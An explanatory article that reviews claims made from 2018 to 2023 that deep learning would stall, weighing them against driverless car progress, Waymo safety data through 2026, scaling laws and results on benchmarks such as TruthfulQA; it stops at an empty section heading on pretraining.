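# Claims from 2018 to 2023 that deep learning was about to stall, and how they fared

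## What was claimed, by whom, and in what circumstances

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numerical weights, a little at a time, to reduce their error on data. It came to dominate artificial intelligence after 2012. Between 2018 and 2023, some researchers and commentators argued that it would soon slow down, or that it could never get past certain limits. They gave different reasons, including the price of computing, the lack of common sense in language systems and the failure of driverless cars to arrive on time. Some had spent their careers opposing neural networks as a complete account of intelligence, while others had helped to invent them.

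### How a deep network learns

Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) explains the method to non-specialists using a network that reads handwritten digits. The first layer of units takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number. These numbers pass through several hidden layers, where each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The last layer has ten units, one for each digit, and the most active unit gives the network's answer.

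At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. But every training image comes with the correct label, so a program can measure the error. Back-propagation then calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the error, to w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is the step size. After many rounds the network identifies digits fairly reliably, though nobody has written down what a 7 looks like. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 with a network of 60 million weights, which learned to sort photographs into roughly a thousand categories from about a million labelled examples.

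In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards instead of labels. It acts, receives a reward and adjusts itself to get more. Researchers call this deep reinforcement learning when the system is a deep network.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. According to Communications of the ACM, the network reads billions of words from the internet and learns to list the most probable next words. The right answer is the word that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. During fine-tuning, which follows, people score the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their scores, and developers use those predictions to improve the language model.

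A model's compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running it. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser estimated, in a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that one of the largest models of 2020 took 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 network. Time magazine names data and algorithms as the other two inputs to progress. A shortage of compute would therefore slow progress less if algorithms improved quickly.

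### The field at the start of 2018

By January 2018 deep networks were the leading method in speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Another DeepMind system had learned to play many Atari video games from the screen's pixels.

Neural networks were weaker at reading. They could pick out the phrase in a paragraph that answered a question, but only if the paragraph stated the answer explicitly. In an experiment that Marcus reports, Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted an irrelevant sentence into the paragraph, and average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. No deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences from background knowledge with close to human accuracy. Chatbots had also disappointed. Facebook launched M as a general-purpose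 assistant in August 2015, then cut it back to a few chores such as calendar entries.

Some specialists already had doubts. In September 2017, MIT Technology Review (2017) wrote that nearly every AI advance its readers had heard of depended on a 30-year-old breakthrough. François Chollet, the Google engineer behind a popular neural network library, said that December that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Hinton, who had helped to pioneer back-propagation, had said he was "deeply suspicious" of it. Expectations outside the laboratories were more optimistic. Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had written that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, either now or in the near future.

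### Claims and releases, 2018 to 2023

The list below places the main claims among OpenAI's main language model releases.

- January 2018: Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, set out ten weaknesses of deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall".
- February 2018: Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, described a method that needed far too much experience and often failed anyway.
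- May 2018: Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, took the troubles of driverless cars as the most visible sign of a coming AI winter, meaning a long fall in funding and interest after AI disappoints expectations.
- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2.
- August 2019 to March 2020: The press took up the idea of a plateau or a winter, in articles such as Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) and the BBC's *Researchers*, and the website AIhub (2020) put the question to seven experts.
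- May 2020: OpenAI presented GPT-3. It had 175 billion weights against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, figures that Kundu, in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, sets side by side.
- July 2020: Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, argued that progress on current lines would soon cost too much.
- January 2022: Lohn and Musser, in their report for CSET, expected the growth in compute to slow for want of money and chips, and because very large models are hard to spread across many processors.
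- March 2022: Marcus returned to the subject in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), this time with doubts about whether larger models would keep getting better.
- June 2022: LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a different design for learning machines, with a predictive model of the world as one of its parts. That summer he also co-wrote an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning on the limits of learning from language.
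- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the fastest-growing consumer software application, according to MIT News.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- April 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the era of giant models was ending, a remark that Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, connects with GPT-4's reported training cost of $100 million.

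GPT-2 came nine months after Piekniewski's post, GPT-3 four months after the BBC's article, and ChatGPT eight months after Marcus's second essay. Critics were therefore often judging a system whose successor was months away, although a release doesn't by itself refute a critic, since a larger model may still fail at the tasks the critic had in mind. Marcus's 2022 essay takes much of its evidence about language from GPT-3, which was by then nearly two years old. Thompson and colleagues published just after GPT-3, but their data covered five better-established tasks, including image classification and translation, and not the open-ended writing that made GPT-3 famous.

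In 2018, Marcus discussed LeCun's plan to train networks on video by having them predict the next frame, with no human labels. The pretraining behind these models applies a similar method to words. Marcus thought the approach useful, but he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". His judgment is a more interesting test than a forecast that overlooked the technique, because he had considered it.

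Talk of an AI winter peaked around the start of 2020. At NeurIPS, the field's main academic conference, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared deep learning researchers to the dog who caught the car. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* reproduces the remark from Wired's report. Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI in Edinburgh, told the BBC there was "a general feeling of plateau". The roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred the term "AI autumn". DeepMind disagreed, and its vice president of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, expected renewed efforts over the next decade to make AI systems more general. In his 2021 book *Rule of the Robots*, the technology writer Martin Ford saw evidence that scaling was faltering but thought any winter would be mild, because the largest companies had already built AI into their businesses.

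### Critics who worked in the field

Several of these critics had no wish to see deep learning fail. Irpan worked on reinforcement learning at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, and said he believed it could be made to work. Jerome Pesenti, who told Wired in December 2019 that "at some point we're going to hit the wall", was in charge of AI at Facebook. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton for their work on neural networks. LeCun's position was especially hard to classify. In Wired's *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense* (2018), he agreed that deep learning needed too much data, could not reason and lacked common sense, but maintained that a properly designed form of it would overcome all three problems.

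Marcus and Piekniewski were further from the mainstream of the field, but both knew the technology. Marcus had founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Piekniewski had proposed his own learning architecture, the Predictive Vision Model. Both had a rival approach to promote, but the optimists at DeepMind and OpenAI also had products and funding at stake. Bengio told the BBC that certain companies with an interest in doing so had overhyped AI during the 2010s.

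Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in 2019 that the field had become too focused on deep learning and was neglecting other ideas, but he also predicted that deep learning alone could drive another twenty years of advances. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said the data supported "continuing success" but that nobody could tell how far it would go.

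### Rate claims, ceiling claims and necessity claims

Talk of walls and winters ran together claims of quite different kinds, and evidence that sinks one kind can leave another untouched.

A rate claim is a claim that progress will slow or stop within some period. Marcus made one in Nautilus in March 2022, when he wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Such claims can in principle be tested over time if they come with a date and a measure of progress, but few came with either. Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, in that both were almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time. He added that the winter might come "sooner rather than later", which is the only part of his prediction that anyone could check.

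A ceiling claim is a claim that deep learning cannot get past a certain level of ability, however long it takes to reach it. Browning and LeCun made a very strong one in *AI and the limits of language*: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". They added that training it until the heat death of the universe would not help. A year of rapid progress does not refute such a claim unless the systems get past the level in question. The claim applies only to systems that learn from text alone, not to deep learning in general, and the design that LeCun proposed the same summer also relies on training neural networks.

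A necessity claim is a claim that progress cannot continue without some further ingredient, such as symbolic rules, which are explicit instructions for manipulating symbols, as in algebra or logic. Marcus made one in 2018, when he wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" if researchers want to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with a human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. Because his claim was about what that goal requires, deep learning could improve for years on the way there without proving him wrong. People can also disagree about what counts as an addition, since AlphaGo already combined neural networks with a search procedure that dates from the 1950s.

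Some of the works fit none of the three definitions very well. Irpan described the state of a technique in 2018, and the "yet" in his title suggests he expected it to change. Thompson and colleagues forecast that if researchers kept increasing compute at the current rate to make progress, the cost would become prohibitive and they would have to find more efficient methods. The summary of WIRED's *Prepare for Artificial Intelligence to Produce Less Wizardry* omits the condition and describes the paper as arguing that progress on some tasks "is likely to slow". Altman's 2023 remark was about model size. He wanted developers to focus on capability instead of parameter count, and he expected models to keep improving "in other ways".

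### What would count as a stall

Deep learning would have stalled if its systems had made no gain on hard tasks for a year or more, or if investment in it had fallen and stayed down. One could happen without the other, since investors can lose patience while researchers are still making progress, or keep funding a field after its researchers have run out of ideas.

Investment would have to fall as it did in AI's two earlier winters to count as a new one; one bad quarter or the collapse of a single product would not be enough. The first winter lasted for much of the 1970s and the second from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the autumn of 2019 in Andrew Ng's newsletter, recounts how each began. British agencies cut funding after James Lighthill's critical report of 1973, and around the same time American officials ended a large research programme on speech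 understanding. In the late 1980s personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive specialised machines that AI software then ran on. A comparable fall after 2018 would have started from a high level, since venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups that year, over 70% more than the year before.

The tasks must be hard because scores on easy ones soon approach the maximum. Scores on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting contest that made deep learning famous, had little room left to rise by 2018, and Piekniewski himself regarded the contest as effectively solved. Scores that level off near a test's maximum are little evidence of how progress is going elsewhere. Slower growth in compute would not be a stall either if better hardware and algorithms made up the difference. In the CSET report, Lohn and Musser expected them to make up only part of it.

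## Driverless car delays as a sign of a coming AI winter

The most concrete argument for a new AI winter in 2018 was based on delays to driverless cars, the use of deep learning most visible to the public. Critics inferred that the technology was weaker than its promoters claimed, and that investors would stop funding it once they noticed. Marcus wrote that if driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, or never became fully autonomous after so many promises, the whole field could face a "sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding".

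Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, published in the summer of 2018, gives machine translation as an example of a field that lost its funding after one product disappointed. In 1966, seven scientists on an American government committee concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The government cancelled its funding, and research on machine translation almost stopped for over a decade.

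### The evidence in 2018

The car companies had set public deadlines. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021.

In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski collected signs that driverless cars would be delayed. The chipmaker Nvidia had promoted "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. According to California's reports for 2017, its test car could not go ten miles without a disengagement, in which the safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, could not recognise a traffic light or stop at an intersection. Musk had also missed the date he promised for a Tesla to drive itself from coast to coast. He said the company could have done it with specialised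 code for that route, but that this would have been brittle and not a general solution.

Piekniewski gave the most weight to a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software had spent several seconds trying to classify what was in front of it. Piekniewski thought the only sensible response was to avoid the obstacle, whatever it was. He argued that human drivers react by reflex and identify the obstacle afterwards, and that developers don't measure or train for such reflexes because people can't easily describe them. End-to-end driving systems skip the classification step, but he thought they could easily learn coincidental patterns, because a camera image contains a huge amount of information and the steering command that labels it contains very little. He wanted networks to learn to predict everything they would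 see next, along with the right action.

That argument is about deep learning itself, not only schedules. But the crash is weak evidence for it, because Piekniewski also read the investigators' report as showing a general failure of system design, and other companies could design their systems differently.

He also tried to measure the mood of the field by counting Andrew Ng's tweets, which averaged 0.802 a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and 0.263 in the first months of 2018. But a forecast based on this count would also have predicted a winter in 2015, when the average fell by almost half, from 0.605 in 2014 to 0.320, before more than doubling in 2016.

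That October, Piekniewski's update, *AI winter* (2018), reported more bad news about driverless cars. Tesla had withdrawn its "full self-driving" option from sale, calling it confusing. Near Phoenix, test cars from Waymo, the Google sister company that led the industry, had trouble with left turns and merging onto freeways. Engineers at Cruise, the driverless car company owned by General Motors, were struggling to make cars recognize whether objects were moving, and a source at General Motors told Reuters that "nothing is on schedule". The main AI conference had nevertheless sold out within minutes, to which Piekniewski replied that hype is a lagging indicator. That may be true, but it meant that neither enthusiasm nor gloom could count against his forecast in the short run.

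### Why disengagements are a poor measure

A disengagement shows little more than that control passed from the software to the driver. A nervous safety driver will take over when the car would have handled the situation. Engineers have to reconstruct each case to find out whether a crash would have followed. The number of disengagements also depends on where the cars drive, so it can fall when a company tests on quiet streets and rise when it moves to a difficult city.

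In a comment on calvinfo's online discussion thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader gives Californian figures for 2024 of about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. If those figures are right, ranking companies by disengagements would have wrongly put Zoox ahead of Waymo, which had by far the larger service.

The industry trend was more informative. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in 2018 that a launch in the early 2020s would require safety drivers to intervene over 60% less often each year than the year before. Popular Science put the actual reduction at 20% in some years and in single digits in others. Interventions would become a thousand times rarer in under eight years if they fell by 60% a year, but this would take thirty-one years at 20%. Moore's doubts about the deadlines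 were well founded and didn't depend on a theory of what neural networks can't do.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Deaths matter more than disengagements, but they are so rare that a test fleet can hardly measure their rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure it. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

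Suppose a driverless car has exactly that death rate. Its chance of getting through any one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the car is no worse than this must drive far enough for a clean record to have only a 5% chance of being luck:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

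A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

The 275 million figure is a best case that assumes nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A company would need 11 billion miles, or roughly five centuries with the same hundred cars, to show that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed. Testing injury rates takes fewer miles because injuries are more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles of human driving. The simplest test would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles.

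Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Regulators had no ready substitute for test-driving as proof of safety. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that federal safety standards did not address automated driving, so a car could comply with all of them and still drive unsafely.

A product that must be this reliable can be very late even while the technology behind it improves fast. A car that needs help every ten thousand miles is a thousand times more reliable than one that needs it every ten, but both need somebody in the driver's seat, so a customer waiting for a driverless car sees no change. Critics fairly replied that rare events also make driving hard to learn. Training data contain few examples of any particular rare event, and a person familiar with Waymo had complained in 2018 that "the edge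 cases are endless". So the delay did reveal a weakness in the technology. But how much that weakness matters depends on the task, and very few tasks require mistakes to be rarer than one in a million miles of driving.

### Missed deadlines and closures

The critics were right that driverless cars would be late. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed twenty forecasts by industry executives that he had first gathered around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judged that none of those had come true.

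Several driverless car companies did not survive the delays. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022. Cruise got further and was the first to run a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In 2023 a human driver hit a person, and a Cruise car then dragged that person tens of feet. The company was not fully open about the accident. General Motors suspended the service late that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

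Cruise's troubles revived talk of an AI winter. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* carried a warning from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had worked in AI since 1976 and founded several robot companies, that another AI winter might be "just around the corner".

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks's predictions are useful because he attached years to them on 1 January 2018 and has graded them publicly ever since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows five about driverless cars, with his comments from January 2026 and from the later *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

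| Event | Brooks's date | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Cruise offered driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023, but Brooks does not count them because remote staff intervened |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026 |
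| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks marked this as correct early, since Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | Not before 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service already looked like this, eight years early, though with remote human help |
| A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars | Between 2027 and 2031 | Brooks knew of no city considering it, with the possible exception of Singapore |

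He did much better than the executives, partly because a "no earlier than" prediction is correct even if the event never happens. His definitions also helped, since they excluded cars that occasionally get advice from a person. The reader who supplied the disengagement figures accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering" for this exclusion. It matters most in the fourth row, because a passenger in San Francisco could already buy a service very like the one he had predicted for the 2030s.

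Brooks's correct judgments about AI in general weaken the winter argument more. He treated the speeds of research, hype and large-scale deployment as separate, and in the same 2018 list he predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He did not know it would be large language models, but he saw that cars could be late without research stopping.

### Waymo in late 2026

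Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that it could reach a million by early 2026. That was too optimistic, as Waymo was still giving only somewhat more than half a million a week in November 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). State data support the general scale, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, although Waymo drove nearly half its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

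Waymo's safety record is now large enough to analyse. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a team at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers using data from 7.14 million driverless miles. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles and been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

The human figure comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. Its researchers give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and count crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt. They also raise the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Airbag deployments, where the researchers make no such adjustment, also show a reduction of 82%.

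The comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways, in cities that get almost no snow. It combines miles driven by different software over several years. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes firm conclusions difficult, because today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo answers this kind of objection by saying that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting them up would leave too few for reliable statistics. The data are public, and there is some outside work on the question. Researchers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety identified 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

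Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's best case, but says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. In an earlier update, Waymo said its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover another 275 million in about sixteen months.

Driverless service has gone worse on freeways, although Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that these were supposed to be the easiest roads. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, paused them nationwide in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were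 holding back traffic. The company reported no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company again stopped all its freeway rides. The pause affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A recall of 4,488 cars followed, which Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, links to 11 entries into closed freeway lanes.

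The cars also still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as stop signs but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks reports a belief that the cars call for help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. Remote staff advise the car but do not steer it, so they do much less than a safety driver would, but the cars are still less independent than executives had promised. Eight years of work has reduced the problems with unusual road layouts and human backup that sceptics described in 2018, but has not removed them.

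### What happened to the money

Investors kept funding driverless cars and AI after 2018. Waymo alone raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities, and by the start of 2026 it was considering a stock market listing at a valuation of around $100 billion. By then, Brooks writes, training a new large language model cost billions of dollars, and companies were building huge data centres full of the most expensive chips. These are individual sums, not yearly totals, but they are inconsistent with a collapse in funding like those of the 1970s and 1980s.

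Cars did fall short of full autonomy after many promises, but the downturn Marcus feared did not follow. He had said only that it could, so this doesn't strictly refute him. Piekniewski had gone further and said that a winter was coming, perhaps soon.

The delays did not bring on an AI winter, partly because of who was paying. In 1966 a single government could end most American research on machine translation. The driverless taxi companies belonged wholly or partly to General Motors, Google's parent company and Amazon, and when General Motors gave up on Cruise, the other two carried on. The other reason is that developers could sell language models, which also use deep learning, at error rates that would have kept a car off the road. A language model's mistakes can be serious, but a user can often catch them before they do any harm.

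## Whether larger models would keep getting better

The highest hopes for language models depended on them making mistakes less often. Developers mostly pursued this by training larger models on more data. Some critics thought that scaling up had already stopped making models more capable, first in image recognition and later in language.

### Image recognition

Chollet's December 2017 remark about "diminishing returns territory", which Marcus quotes in full, applied only to "most problems where deep learning has enabled transformationally better solutions", such as vision and speech. Returns can diminish on nearly solved problems while others, such as understanding text, still have plenty of room for progress.

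In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski argued more broadly that extra compute would help little without far more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He compared ImageNet results with OpenAI's chart of the compute used to train well-known systems, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 network. He concluded that image classification had more or less stopped improving at about 100 times AlexNet's compute. The systems that used the most compute played games, and much of that compute went into simulating the games to produce training data.

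He was right that scaling requires data but wrong about where it could come from. In the same month, *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan et al., 2018) described networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, with users' hashtags as labels. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the best one classified 85.4% of test images correctly. Google's CoCa model reached 91.0% in 2022, cutting errors by more than a third. Language models had an even larger supply of data in ordinary text.

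### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. For language models, the error is usually the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

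Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss fell smoothly as size, data or compute grew. For compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, they fitted:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, with C₀ ≈ 310 million petaflop/s-days

A petaflop/s-day is about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula gives a loss of 310,000^0.05, or about 1.88, for 1,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, and 31,000^0.05, or about 1.68, for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, an 11% reduction. In this example, the probability the model typically assigns to the right token rises from about 15% to 19%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

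Diminishing returns were therefore part of the scaling laws from the start, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The case for larger models depended on small falls in loss producing worthwhile gains in ability. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it must eventually flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

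L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the added loss from limited model size and limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

By this formula, Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, was trained on too little data. It had 300 billion training tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, where the 0.05 comes from limited model size and the 0.25 from limited data. With the same compute, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens should reach 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 if the terms are added before rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range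 of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team advised increasing both by the same factor, a little over three. Developers had followed the earlier advice, so some of the disappointing results from very large models reflected a shortage of data rather than a limit to scaling.

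### Marcus's objections in 2022

Marcus published his essay in Nautilus less than three weeks before the Chinchilla paper. He objected that a model could get better at predicting words without gaining the "deep comprehension true AI would require". The scaling laws are consistent with his objection, since they relate loss to compute and can't be used to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Chinchilla's exam results show that a lower loss could bring better answers for the same compute, though a high score on a multiple-choice exam doesn't prove comprehension.

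He also correctly pointed out that the laws were only observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and might not hold forever. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the data and moved the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions for large training runs were less accurate the further those runs were, in compute, from the runs used to fit it. But knowing that a trend might break gives no reason to expect it to break soon, or to expect slower progress when it does.

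Marcus's most specific objection was that scaling had begun "to falter on some measures, such as toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning, and common sense". He drew partly on the Gopher paper. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compares Gopher with smaller models across 152 tasks. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language. It helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, and on a few tasks, including high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Larger models also continued toxic prompts with more toxic text than smaller ones did. Rae's team thought scale alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Marcus's reading was fair on these points, although Gopher improved on most of the tasks.

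Marcus was less accurate about Google's LaMDA, a family of chatbot models with up to 137 billion weights. According to him, Google had concluded that bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) did find that size alone barely improved safety. But larger models made more claims that outside sources supported, though still well short of human performance. Fine-tuning on examples that people had rated and giving the model a search tool improved both safety and factual accuracy.

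### Tests on which larger models did worse

The best evidence for Marcus on truthfulness came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested models on 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question was what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Nothing much happens, but many web pages say it causes arthritis. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, a model with 6 billion weights scored 17 percentage points below one with 125 million.

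The explanation supports Marcus's point about prediction. A model that predicts human writing better will also reproduce human misconceptions better, so a lower loss can make its answers worse. However, the researchers had tested many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped most of those it reliably got right, which made the test harder for large models in particular. The trend also didn't last. On a multiple-choice version, with ten worked examples in the prompt, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 66.7% for Chinchilla and 43.7% for Gopher, neither of which had been trained on human feedback.

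In 2022, another group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One task told a model to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to finish it the usual way. Another asked whether a bet had been a good decision. In the prompt's examples, every good bet had also paid off, so larger models learned to judge the bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

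Most of these declines reversed at a larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on Google models, the largest of which had 540 billion weights and had used five times the compute of the largest models in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, and kept falling on four. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on the betting task as well. Because the contest had searched for failures, it showed that scale could make a model worse at something, but not that this was common.

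### Human feedback and the end of giant models

Much of the improvement that users noticed after 2022 came from training done after pretraining. Besides training on human ratings, developers used instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this combination at OpenAI. Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On TruthfulQA, the new models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

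Marcus knew of this work. In Nautilus he mocked OpenAI's new system for inventing experts who believed that eating a sock helps the brain after meditation. The example was real, but he treated it as evidence that the method had failed, when it was already making such errors less frequent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits his view of size better. Before training on human feedback, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of its gain came after that training. Increasing size did not reliably reduce false answers, but developers found a better way to do so without giving up deep learning.

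By 2023 some of the people closest to OpenAI also expected less from making models larger. In April Altman said that the era of giant models was ending, and he compared the pursuit of more weights to chipmakers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. In October Bill Gates, who co-founded OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. He acknowledged that OpenAI's staff disagreed and that he might be wrong, and he still expected models to become cheaper and more accurate.

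### Pretraining from GPT-4 to November 2026

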